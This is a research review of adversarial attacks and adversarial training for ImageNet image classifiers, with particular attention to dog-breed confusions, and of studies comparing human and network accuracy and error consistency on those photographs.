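Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied which wrong labels networks give to altered pictures. They started with 19,025 validation photographs that seven networks had all classified correctly, altered them to fool one network, and studied the versions that also fooled another. Of the 53,294 such versions made from photographs of dogs and their relatives, 84.6 per cent received the label of another class in that group. A wrong class chosen at random would be in the group only about 13 per cent of the time,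 since the group has 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Among all the altered pictures, 71 per cent received a label that had been in the top five for the original photograph.

One of the two attacks could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, far more than most tests allow, so these percentages may not hold for smaller changes. But Ozbulak and colleagues reported similar patterns for both attacks and every network.

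Kurakin and colleagues seem to have been the first to point out the problem this creates for research. They called it uninteresting when an attack on ImageNet mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. To get more serious errors, they targeted the class that the network considered least likely:

**x**ₜ₊₁ = Clip(**x**ₜ − *α* sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, **x**ₜ, *y*_LL))), where *y*_LL is the class with the lowest probability for the original picture

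The minus sign reduces the loss for the target class, and Clip keeps each pixel value within *ε* of the original. For an image of a dog, the target class might be "aeroplane". The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeated the argument about breeds when describing this method.

Another solution is to merge the breeds. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used Restricted ImageNet, a reduced collection in which all 118 kinds of domestic dog form one class, "dog". The other classes are broad groups such as "cat", "bird" and "insect". An attack on a dog image therefore succeeds only if it makes the network choose a class other than "dog".

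The reason Tsipras and colleagues gave for the merger was that training a network to resist attacks on the full ImageNet was difficult and took a lot of computation, not that merging would prevent breed swaps. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), which tested people as well as networks, also grouped photographs of many breeds under "dog".

For breed identification, though, confusing the two corgi breeds is the kind of mistake that matters, and accuracy on Restricted ImageNet does not measure how easily an attack can cause it.

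### Training on attacked pictures

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the fast method in small steps:

**x**ₜ₊₁ = Π(**x**ₜ + *α* sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, **x**ₜ, *y*)))

The projection Π moves any value beyond the limit back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the limit is a change of 8 levels, each step is 2 levels and the gradient always points upwards. Over seven steps, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there. Without the projection, it would reach 134.

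PGD starts from a random point within the limit, so a different start might lead to a much worse perturbation. To check, the team ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The final losses for each picture were close together, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find a much more damaging perturbation.

Adversarial training then teaches the network to classify the attacked pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

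min_θ E[max_{**δ** ∈ *S*} *L*(*θ*, **x** + **δ**, *y*)]

*S* is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner part finds the most damaging perturbation for each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. GroupDRO has the same form, but takes the maximum over groups of photographs instead of changes to pixels.

For a linear classifier, the inner part can be solved exactly by subtracting *ε* Σᵢ|*w*ᵢ| from the gap. With a limit of 2/255, training would treat the Pembroke's lead of 0.8 as −0.38 and count the picture as an error. Training could correct this by increasing the gap or by relying less on many small weights.

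A deep network has no such shortcut, so the procedure runs PGD on every batch of pictures before each update. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. The network also needs more capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned only to give the same answer to every picture.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten broad classes, with a limit of 8/255. After ordinary training, their large network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3 per cent on unaltered pictures and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack.

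Tsipras and colleagues varied the limit. Their ordinarily trained network scored 92.2 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Limit | Ordinary training, attacked pictures | Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack at every limit, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 2.6 points at the smallest limit and 12.6 points at the largest.

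To explain this, they constructed a simple mathematical case. Suppose a strong trait with a value of +1 or −1 points to the right breed in 95 per cent of photographs. There are also 10,000 weak measurements, each with a mean of 0.03 for breed A and −0.03 for breed B, and a standard deviation of 1. One weak measurement is right only 51 per cent of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and it is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

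An attack that can change every measurement by 0.06 makes breed A's weak measurements look exactly like breed B's, but the change is too small to reverse the strong trait.

| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong trait alone | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of the weak measurements | 99.9% | 0.1% |

No rule can be nearly perfect on both unaltered and attacked photographs. After the attack, a dog of breed A with a reliable strong trait looks just like an unaltered dog of breed B whose strong trait is misleading. A rule must give both dogs the same answer, so it can be right about the first only if it is wrong about the second. Dogs with a misleading strong trait make up 5 per cent of the unaltered photographs. A rule that is 99 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs can be wrong about at most a fifth of these dogs. It can then be right about at most a fifth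 of the attacked dogs with a reliable trait, or 19 per cent of all dogs.

In general, if the ordinary error rate is *δ* and the strong trait is right with probability *p*, accuracy under this attack is at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). More training photographs would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the measurements themselves. However, the proof applies only to data of this kind. Real breeds may have a trait that is both reliable and hard to alter, even if networks have not learned to use it.

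### Defences that failed

A defence can seem to work because the test is too weak. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only against the fast method could learn the narrow set of perturbations it produces. When the limit on perturbation size was large, these networks had no resistance to PGD. Training on random noise protects a network much less than training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent by training it on adversarial examples, but training it on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the rate between 86 and 91 per cent.

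Some claims of robustness were impossible. Mądry and colleagues noted that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70 per cent accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could identify the original.

Other defences hide the gradient without removing the vulnerability. For example, a program could round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. The gradient would then be zero almost everywhere, so the fast method would have no direction to follow. But a perturbation that changes the answer could still exist, and an attacker might find it by trying changes and watching the output, or by attacking a similar network and relying on transfer.

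RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every network with the same program, AutoAttack. This runs four attacks, including one called Square that needs no gradients, and counts a picture as correct only if the network's answer survives all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows why several attacks are necessary. It tested 152-layer ResNets that identify people from photographs of their faces, a task that also has look-alike classes. One network had been through a form of training called MID, which is meant to protect the privacy of the training data. These are the results for 1,024 pictures, with a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255:

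| Network | Unaltered pictures | Square alone | Most damaging single attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 88.8% | 0.9% | 0% |

The network with MID had no correct answers left after all four attacks, although the Square results alone would have made it look highly resistant. The experiment did not include an ordinary breed classifier, but one would probably do as badly as the ordinary face classifier.

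### How robust are current ImageNet networks?

For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a limit of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 networks on this part of the leaderboard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a number of them again on 1,000 validation photographs, including these five:

| Network | Year | Weights, millions | Unaltered pictures | PGD | AutoAttack |
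|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 50 layers | 2020 | 68.9 | 70.5% | 43.7% | 40.0% |
| Swin-B, a vision transformer | 2022 | 87.8 | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Small vision transformer with convolutions in its first layers | 2023 | 22.8 | 73.4% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Small ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 2023 | 50.3 | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B, trained differently | 2024 | 87.8 | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |

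Although the leaderboard includes higher scores, these show how difficult the problem remains. Even the two best networks here misclassified nearly half of the pictures when AutoAttack could change each value by up to four brightness levels, compared with 21 and 25 per cent of the unaltered pictures. With 1,000 pictures, each score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between those two is too small to show which network is more robust. The 14-point difference between the two versions of Swin-B is much larger than the margin, and training probably explains most of it because both versions have the same number of weights.

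*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The table does not show that pattern, since the 2024 Swin-B beats the 2020 ResNet on both measures. Better designs and training can raise both scores, even if adversarial training still lowers ordinary accuracy for a given network. To measure that loss, VanillaBench looks up the ordinary accuracy of the same design trained without adversarial training. Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one would mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in size and design.

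The scores are hard to apply to dogs because AutoAttack counts any wrong class as a failure, so mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier counts the same as mistaking it for a teapot. Robust accuracy on the dog classes alone may be lower than the average, because so many breeds closely resemble another, but it may be much higher if any dog breed counts as correct.

These results also come from image classifiers, so they do not measure how often a chat model would name the wrong breed under attack. Training on web pictures does not guarantee resistance to such attacks, since CLIP's advantage was largely limited to natural images.

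### Do the perturbations contain real information?

The linear explanation describes how small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to such faint patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these patterns do predict the label. They called them non-robust features, which are useful on ordinary pictures but can be reversed by a small perturbation. The 10,000 weak measurements in the earlier example are features of this kind.

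Their best-known experiment used pictures whose labels look wrong:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a trained network answer "cat".
3. Put the altered picture in a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

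The new network recognised ordinary cats far more often than chance, even though the training images labelled "cat" looked like dogs and other things. Those labels were random with respect to the visible animal, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. The patterns in the perturbations must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats.

The example with two breeds gives the same result. If the new labels are random, the strong trait no longer predicts them, but the perturbation makes all the weak measurements match them. A network trained on such data would learn to use only the weak measurements, and would classify 99.9 per cent of unaltered dogs correctly.

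This account also explains transfer. Two networks trained separately on dogs can learn the same faint patterns because those patterns help both, so a perturbation that reverses the patterns misleads both. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the finding, concludes that sensitivity to these patterns is not merely due to overfitting to noise in one training set. People may miss the patterns because human vision is less acute, or because the patterns are spread too thinly across the picture.

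Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that some perturbations contain no patterns that help classify ordinary pictures. He constructed perturbations that fooled a particular network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. This is compatible with the relabelling experiment, which shows that perturbations can contain predictive patterns, not that they always do.

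*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose the feature for pointed ears overlaps with a hundred unrelated features, and each adds 5 per cent of its own value to the ear feature. Raising all hundred by 0.1 would add 0.5 to the ear feature without any change to the ears. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same kind of accumulation for pixels, but this one happens inside the network.

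If superposition were the whole explanation, a network with enough units to keep its features separate should resist attacks without losing accuracy. But some loss may be unavoidable if Ilyas and colleagues are right, because a robust network has to give up patterns that help it classify ordinary pictures. Tsipras and colleagues found signs that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones. When they allowed much larger changes, the pictures that fooled ordinary networks just looked noisy, while those that fooled robust networks often had visible traits of the class they were mistaken for.

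## How do people compare with machines?

Trained people and the best networks of 2020 were about equally accurate on ImageNet as a whole. But people made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs, and very few on everyday objects, while the networks' accuracy varied much less between animals and objects.

### One annotator against GoogLeNet

The best-known figure for human accuracy on ImageNet comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues found that untrained people had great difficulty choosing among 1,000 classes, most often because they did not know that the right class existed. The team therefore relied on two annotators who had practised first. For each photograph, the annotator picked five classes from a list that showed 13 example pictures beside every name. This took about a minute on average, but identifying a dog breed or monkey species could take several minutes.

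| | Practice photographs | Test photographs | Person's top-5 error | GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The first annotator's lead of 1.7 points over GoogLeNet was statistically significant (*p* = 0.022). A paired comparison gives slightly stronger evidence. On 118 photographs, only one of them was right, and the annotator was right on 72 of these. If the two were equally accurate, the annotator would be right on at least 72 of the 118 only about 1 per cent of the time.

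The second annotator did much worse, and nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right class on the list. Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted the errors on the first annotator's 1,500 photographs by cause. These are the main ones:

| Cause of error | First annotator | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained classes, such as dogs, monkeys and snakes | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Did not know the class was an option | 18 (24%) | – |
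| Several objects in the picture | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
| Too few example pictures | 4 (5%) | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 (21%) |
| Filter that changed the colours or contrast | 0 | 13 (13%) |
| Drawing, toy or other abstract form | 0 | 6 (6%) |

The annotator made four times as many fine-grained errors as GoogLeNet, despite having five guesses for each photograph. Without those errors, the annotator's error rate would have been 3.2 per cent and GoogLeNet's 6.3.

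GoogLeNet had a large advantage over the human annotators because it trained on hundreds of labelled photographs of every class. Thirteen examples can mislead an annotator, who may wrongly rule out a brown kelpie if all the kelpies shown are black. Russakovsky and colleagues expected specialists to make far fewer fine-grained errors.

They found only about five wrong labels among the 1,500, far fewer than later audits of ImageNet would suggest. Some of the 28 fine-grained answers counted as the annotator's errors may therefore have been correct.

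### Five people and a dog-show judge

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a more thorough comparison, which took about a year. The team tested five of the paper's co-authors, A to E, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to spend the time needed.

A, B and C first spent three months reviewing 182,597 predictions by 72 networks on 40,683 photographs. They marked each prediction as right or wrong, which allowed the team to use multi-label accuracy. The three then took a break of about six months so that they would not remember the answers. After the break, all five people trained on 3,000 other photographs. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, with immediate feedback, and wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart. A dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped them with similar breeds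 and particularly difficult photographs.

The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and 1,000 from the newer ImageNetV2. The five people could consult their guide and 100 training photographs of each class. They spent a median of 26 seconds per photograph and up to 40 minutes on the hardest. The best network in the table was trained on a billion Instagram pictures before it was trained on ImageNet.

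| | All, ImageNet | All, V2 | Without dogs, ImageNet | Without dogs, V2 | Objects only, ImageNet | Objects only, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 94.2% | 93.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
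| ResNet, 50 layers | 84.2% | 75.7% | 84.9% | 76.8% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 96.0% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

Leaving out the dogs raised the people's accuracy by nearly 2 points on average, but the best network's by only half a point. To check whether this was just because there were fewer classes, the team instead removed 118 classes at random, 1,000 times. The change was always smaller than when the dogs were removed.

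The table also allows a rough estimate of accuracy on dogs alone. The sample gave every class equal weight, so about 118 of every 1,000 photographs should show dogs. If *a* is the accuracy on all photographs and *b* the accuracy without dogs, the accuracy on dogs is (*a* − 0.882*b*)/0.118. On the ImageNet photographs, this gives about 92 per cent for the best network and between 75 and 87 per cent for the five people. On ImageNetV2, it gives about 86 per cent for the network and between 74 and 91 per cent for the people. Because the sample contains so few dogs, each estimate has a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points. The network was probably better than most of the five people at recognising breeds in the ImageNet photographs, but its lead was smaller on ImageNetV2.

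On ImageNetV2, all five people scored within 1 point of their ImageNet accuracy, while the networks in the table fell by 5.9 and 8.5 points. Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the networks' drop to harder photographs. If they are right, careful people could overcome the extra difficulty, perhaps because they had more time to study each picture than the workers whose votes were used to measure it.

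Person E beat the best network on ImageNet (*p* = 0.037), but E was the best of five people, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The result on ImageNetV2 is much firmer, since even person B beat the network there (*p* = 0.0002). The five people also decided which answers counted as correct. To reduce bias, they reviewed their own answers mixed with those of networks, but if all five made the same mistake about a breed, it could still have been accepted.

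### What "superhuman" meant

Shankar and colleagues date the first claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet to early 2015, when a paper on a new network included the words "surpassing human-level performance" in its title. The usual human baseline was the 5.1 per cent error rate of the first annotator, who had practised on 500 photographs. "Superhuman" therefore meant that a network with five guesses made fewer mistakes than this one person.

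The claim did not hold for better-trained people with only one guess. The five people in the 2020 study scored 3 to 9 points higher on multi-label accuracy than the networks of early 2015. The claim also did not mean that the network was better than a dog breeder at recognising breeds, or that it would stay ahead on photographs from another source.

Networks have since improved. The vision transformer that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed in 2022 had a multi-label accuracy of 97.9 per cent, slightly above person E's 97.3 per cent. The two figures come from different samples, and the review favoured the network, but people probably no longer have a clear lead on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

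### What expertise changes

Neither study set out to test dog specialists. Psychologists have done so, mainly to learn whether experience changes the way people see.

Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, started from the finding that turning pictures upside down makes faces much harder to recognise, but has less effect on houses and landscapes. All faces have the same basic layout, so people have to tell them apart by small differences in proportion and spacing. Diamond and Carey suggested that these differences are hard to judge upside down. Dogs of one breed also share a layout. If dog experts tell them apart by similar differences, turning the pictures upside down should harm their recognition of dogs as much as it harms everyone's recognition of faces.

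Sixteen specialists in sporting dogs, who had worked with dogs for an average of 31 years, and 32 students studied photographs of Irish setters and cocker spaniels. They then saw pairs of dogs of the same breed and picked the one they had seen before. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Half of the students studied the dogs in smaller sets to make the task easier.

| | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
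| Specialists, dogs | 81% | 59% |
| Students, dogs in smaller sets | 79% | 81% |
| Students, dogs in larger sets | 73% | 71% |
| Everyone, faces | 88% | 65% |

The specialists lost 22 points on upside-down dogs, about as much as everyone lost on faces, while the students' scores hardly changed. An earlier version of the experiment used three breeds that were mostly not the specialists' own, and the difference between specialists and students was not statistically significant. The effect may therefore depend on knowing the particular breed.

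The specialists did not remember upright dogs significantly better than the students did. Diamond and Carey attributed this to the specialists' age, which averaged 64, because older people tend to do worse on such memory tests.

Later evidence contradicts the comparison with faces. *No face-like processing for objects-of-expertise in three behavioural tasks* (2007) tested dog experts who had shown they could tell apart dogs of the breed they specialised in. It found no sign that they processed dogs as people process faces, even in a test with upside-down pictures. Expertise may still change what people see, but not necessarily in the way Diamond and Carey proposed.

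The evidence that experts recognise breeds faster is more consistent. In Tanaka and Taylor's speed test, dog experts took 608 milliseconds to confirm that a picture showed a particular breed, while bird experts took 731 for the same dogs. To confirm that the picture showed a dog, dog experts took 630 milliseconds and bird experts took 638. When asked to describe breeds, the dog experts also listed more features of size and colour, an average of 2.3 per breed compared with 1.4.

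Tanaka and Curran, in *A Neural Basis for Expert Object Recognition*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of dog and bird experts. One response, about 164 milliseconds after a picture appeared, was stronger when the experts categorised animals from their own field. A difference this early suggests that expertise affects recognition itself, not just the choice of a name afterwards.

The five people in the ImageNet study had trained for about two months, so their scores do not show the limit of human ability on dogs. But a single specialist might not do much better on all 118 breeds, because dog experts usually concentrate on one or two. A stronger human baseline might need a panel of specialists.

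### Do people and networks miss the same photographs?

Two systems can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. Error consistency measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. In the formula below, *c*_obs is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is:

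*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency is the excess over that figure, as a share of the largest excess possible:

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains that *κ* is 0 if the observers agree only as often as chance predicts, positive if they agree more often and negative if less. Correcting for chance matters because accurate observers agree on most pictures even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two such observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on 90.5 per cent of pictures.

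Russakovsky and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate *κ* for the first annotator and GoogLeNet:

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator right | 1,352 | 72 | 1,424 |
| Annotator wrong | 46 | 30 | 76 |
| Total | 1,398 | 102 | 1,500 |

They were both right or both wrong on 1,382 photographs, so *c*_obs is 0.921. The annotator's accuracy was 0.949 and GoogLeNet's 0.932, which gives:

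*c*_exp = 0.949 × 0.932 + 0.051 × 0.068 = 0.888

*κ* = (0.921 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.30

If the person and the network had made unrelated errors, both would have been wrong on about 5 photographs. They were both wrong on 30, so some photographs were hard for both. Wrong labels could explain a little of this overlap. If all five mislabelled photographs the team found were among the 30, removing them would lower *κ* to 0.26.

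The two annotators did not agree any more closely with each other. Of the 204 photographs they both labelled, both were right on 174 and both wrong on 5, while only the first was right on 19 and only the second on 6. That gives a *κ* of 0.23, although with so few errors the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.51. The second annotator also had little practice. These numbers are too small to show whether people's mistakes are more like each other's than like GoogLeNet's.

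The 2020 study also found partial overlap between the errors of people and networks. All five people missed the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks missed the same 27, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two photographs, both of dogs, were on both lists, but if the lists were unrelated we would expect almost no overlap in a sample of 2,000.

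Error consistency is a limited measure for breeds because it does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person gives a nearly correct answer and a network gives an absurd one for the same image, the two errors count as agreement.

The possible values of *κ* also depend on accuracy. Suppose a person recognises 70 per cent of some distorted pictures and a network 95 per cent. Even if the person misses every picture that the network misses, they agree on only 75 per cent. Chance agreement is 68 per cent, so *κ* cannot exceed 0.07/0.32, or 0.22. As a network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, its error consistency with people must approach zero, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). Some researchers have therefore proposed rescaling *κ* between its lowest and highest possible values, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*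 (2025) reports.

### Do larger models err more like people?

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not more consistent with people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a more mixed result from a much larger test.

Researchers showed pictures to 90 people in a darkened laboratory and collected 85,120 answers. The pictures came from 17 collections, which included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or blur. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned image that limited further processing. People then chose one of 16 broad categories, such as chair, dog or aeroplane. The researchers gave the same pictures to 52 models and converted the models' answers to the same categories.

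The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the collections. More training data made the biggest difference. Large convolutional networks trained on up to 940 million pictures did better than a small vision transformer trained on one million. The largest transformer, trained on 14 million, had a higher average accuracy than people across all 17 collections.

The models still made different errors from people, though most made similar errors to one another, even when their training methods were very different. In many cases, consistency with people improved when the training set was 10 to 1,000 times as large, but not on every collection.

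Training against adversarial perturbations made models rely more on shape, as people do, but also made them less accurate on pictures with random damage. Rotating pictures by 90 degrees lowered these models' accuracy by 50 per cent.

More recent results still show a difference between people and models. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images designed for models trained on web-scale collections, found error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45. It describes the remaining differences as quite large, because the maximum is 1.

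People do not reach 1 with one another either. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), ten people identified silhouettes, and the average error consistency across the 45 pairs was 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Compared with that average, a model's score of 0.45 looks fairly human, although the two studies used different pictures. *LAION-C* could not measure consistency between people because each participant saw different images.

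### Can adversarial images mislead people?

People hardly notice most adversarial perturbations but are not completely immune to them. Elsayed and colleagues (2018, cited by Shankar and colleagues) made adversarial examples that misled both networks and people who had limited time to look.

If a pattern computed from networks can influence people, human vision must respond to some of the same information. This fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations can contain patterns that actually predict the class. But the result concerns people under time pressure, who may make mistakes they would correct with a longer look, so it is not evidence that people are as vulnerable as networks.

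The study also leaves open whether a perturbation could make a person confuse two breeds, because the researchers grouped many breeds together as "dog". Breeds might be easier to confuse than broader classes, since a small change to the picture might be enough to sway a person who is already unsure whether a terrier is a Norwich or a Norfolk. An experiment would have to compare the perturbation with random noise of the same size, because any damage to the picture could make people less accurate.

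### Do networks see as people do?

There are good reasons to use deep networks as models of human vision. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, they are the only models that work directly from images and reach human accuracy on tests such as ImageNet. Networks trained for such tasks also predict the activity of nerve cells better than any other models.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) disagree, arguing in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that success on benchmarks is weak evidence that a network's vision resembles a person's. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) had raised the related concern that networks do very well on particular tasks and datasets but are much less flexible than human vision.

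The ImageNet studies support Bowers and colleagues' main point. The first annotator and GoogLeNet had error rates within 2 percentage points of each other, yet small objects caused a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. No one could have predicted this difference from the error rates alone. Yuille and Liu's concern is less well supported now, at least for distorted images, since the best models have matched or beaten people on many of them since 2021.

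Differences in behaviour are not conclusive either. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when they reflect a real difference in ability and when they are only superficial. A fair comparison has to separate competence, which is the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, which is what a person or machine does on a particular occasion.

Nearly half of the second ImageNet annotator's errors came from overlooking a class on the list, so those errors showed unfamiliarity with the test more than an inability to recognise the objects. Test conditions matter for machines too. GoogLeNet processed a picture 224 pixels wide, while people in the 2020 study could take 40 minutes and look up examples. People in the laboratory study had a fifth of a second. Whether people or machines appear better at recognising objects depends partly on the conditions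 researchers choose.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a case in which the choice of pictures may have produced the difference between people and machines. Ullman and colleagues had repeatedly cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. They then measured how far recognition dropped between the last version most people recognised and the next one. A fall from 90 to 20 per cent, for example, would be a drop of 0.7. The average drop was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machines. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision used features that the machines lacked.

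But they had used people's answers to decide where to stop cropping, so the pictures were at the limit of human recognition. When researchers in a later study selected the crops using a network's answers, the network had a moderately large drop and people had a small one. The selection methods also differed in other ways, so the later study did not settle whether people and machines would behave alike under equivalent conditions, but it did show that the original result was weak evidence of a difference in competence.

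People may also judge machines against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Trained people probably misidentified between one in eight and one in four dog breeds. Without that comparison, a network that misidentifies one in ten may seem poor.

Geirhos and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that the gap is closing, because larger training sets improved accuracy and often made models' errors more like people's. The evidence for better accuracy is much stronger. Improvement in error consistency was uneven, and the best models' error consistency scores were still well below 1 in 2025. Higher accuracy can itself lower error consistency, so the measure may understate how similar a very accurate model is to people.

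Other researchers doubt that scale is enough. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), which cites Bowers and colleagues, calls for better learning algorithms as well as better data. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) states the objection in its title. These views can be right even as benchmark scores rise, since a model could become more accurate by using cues that people do not use.

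The error consistency tests in this section have little to do with breeds, because the largest treated "dog" as a single category. A better test would give the same photographs of similar breeds to dog specialists and to several generations of networks, and record which wrong breed each chose. If larger networks confused the same pairs of breeds as the specialists, that would be stronger evidence of human-like recognition than a higher score.
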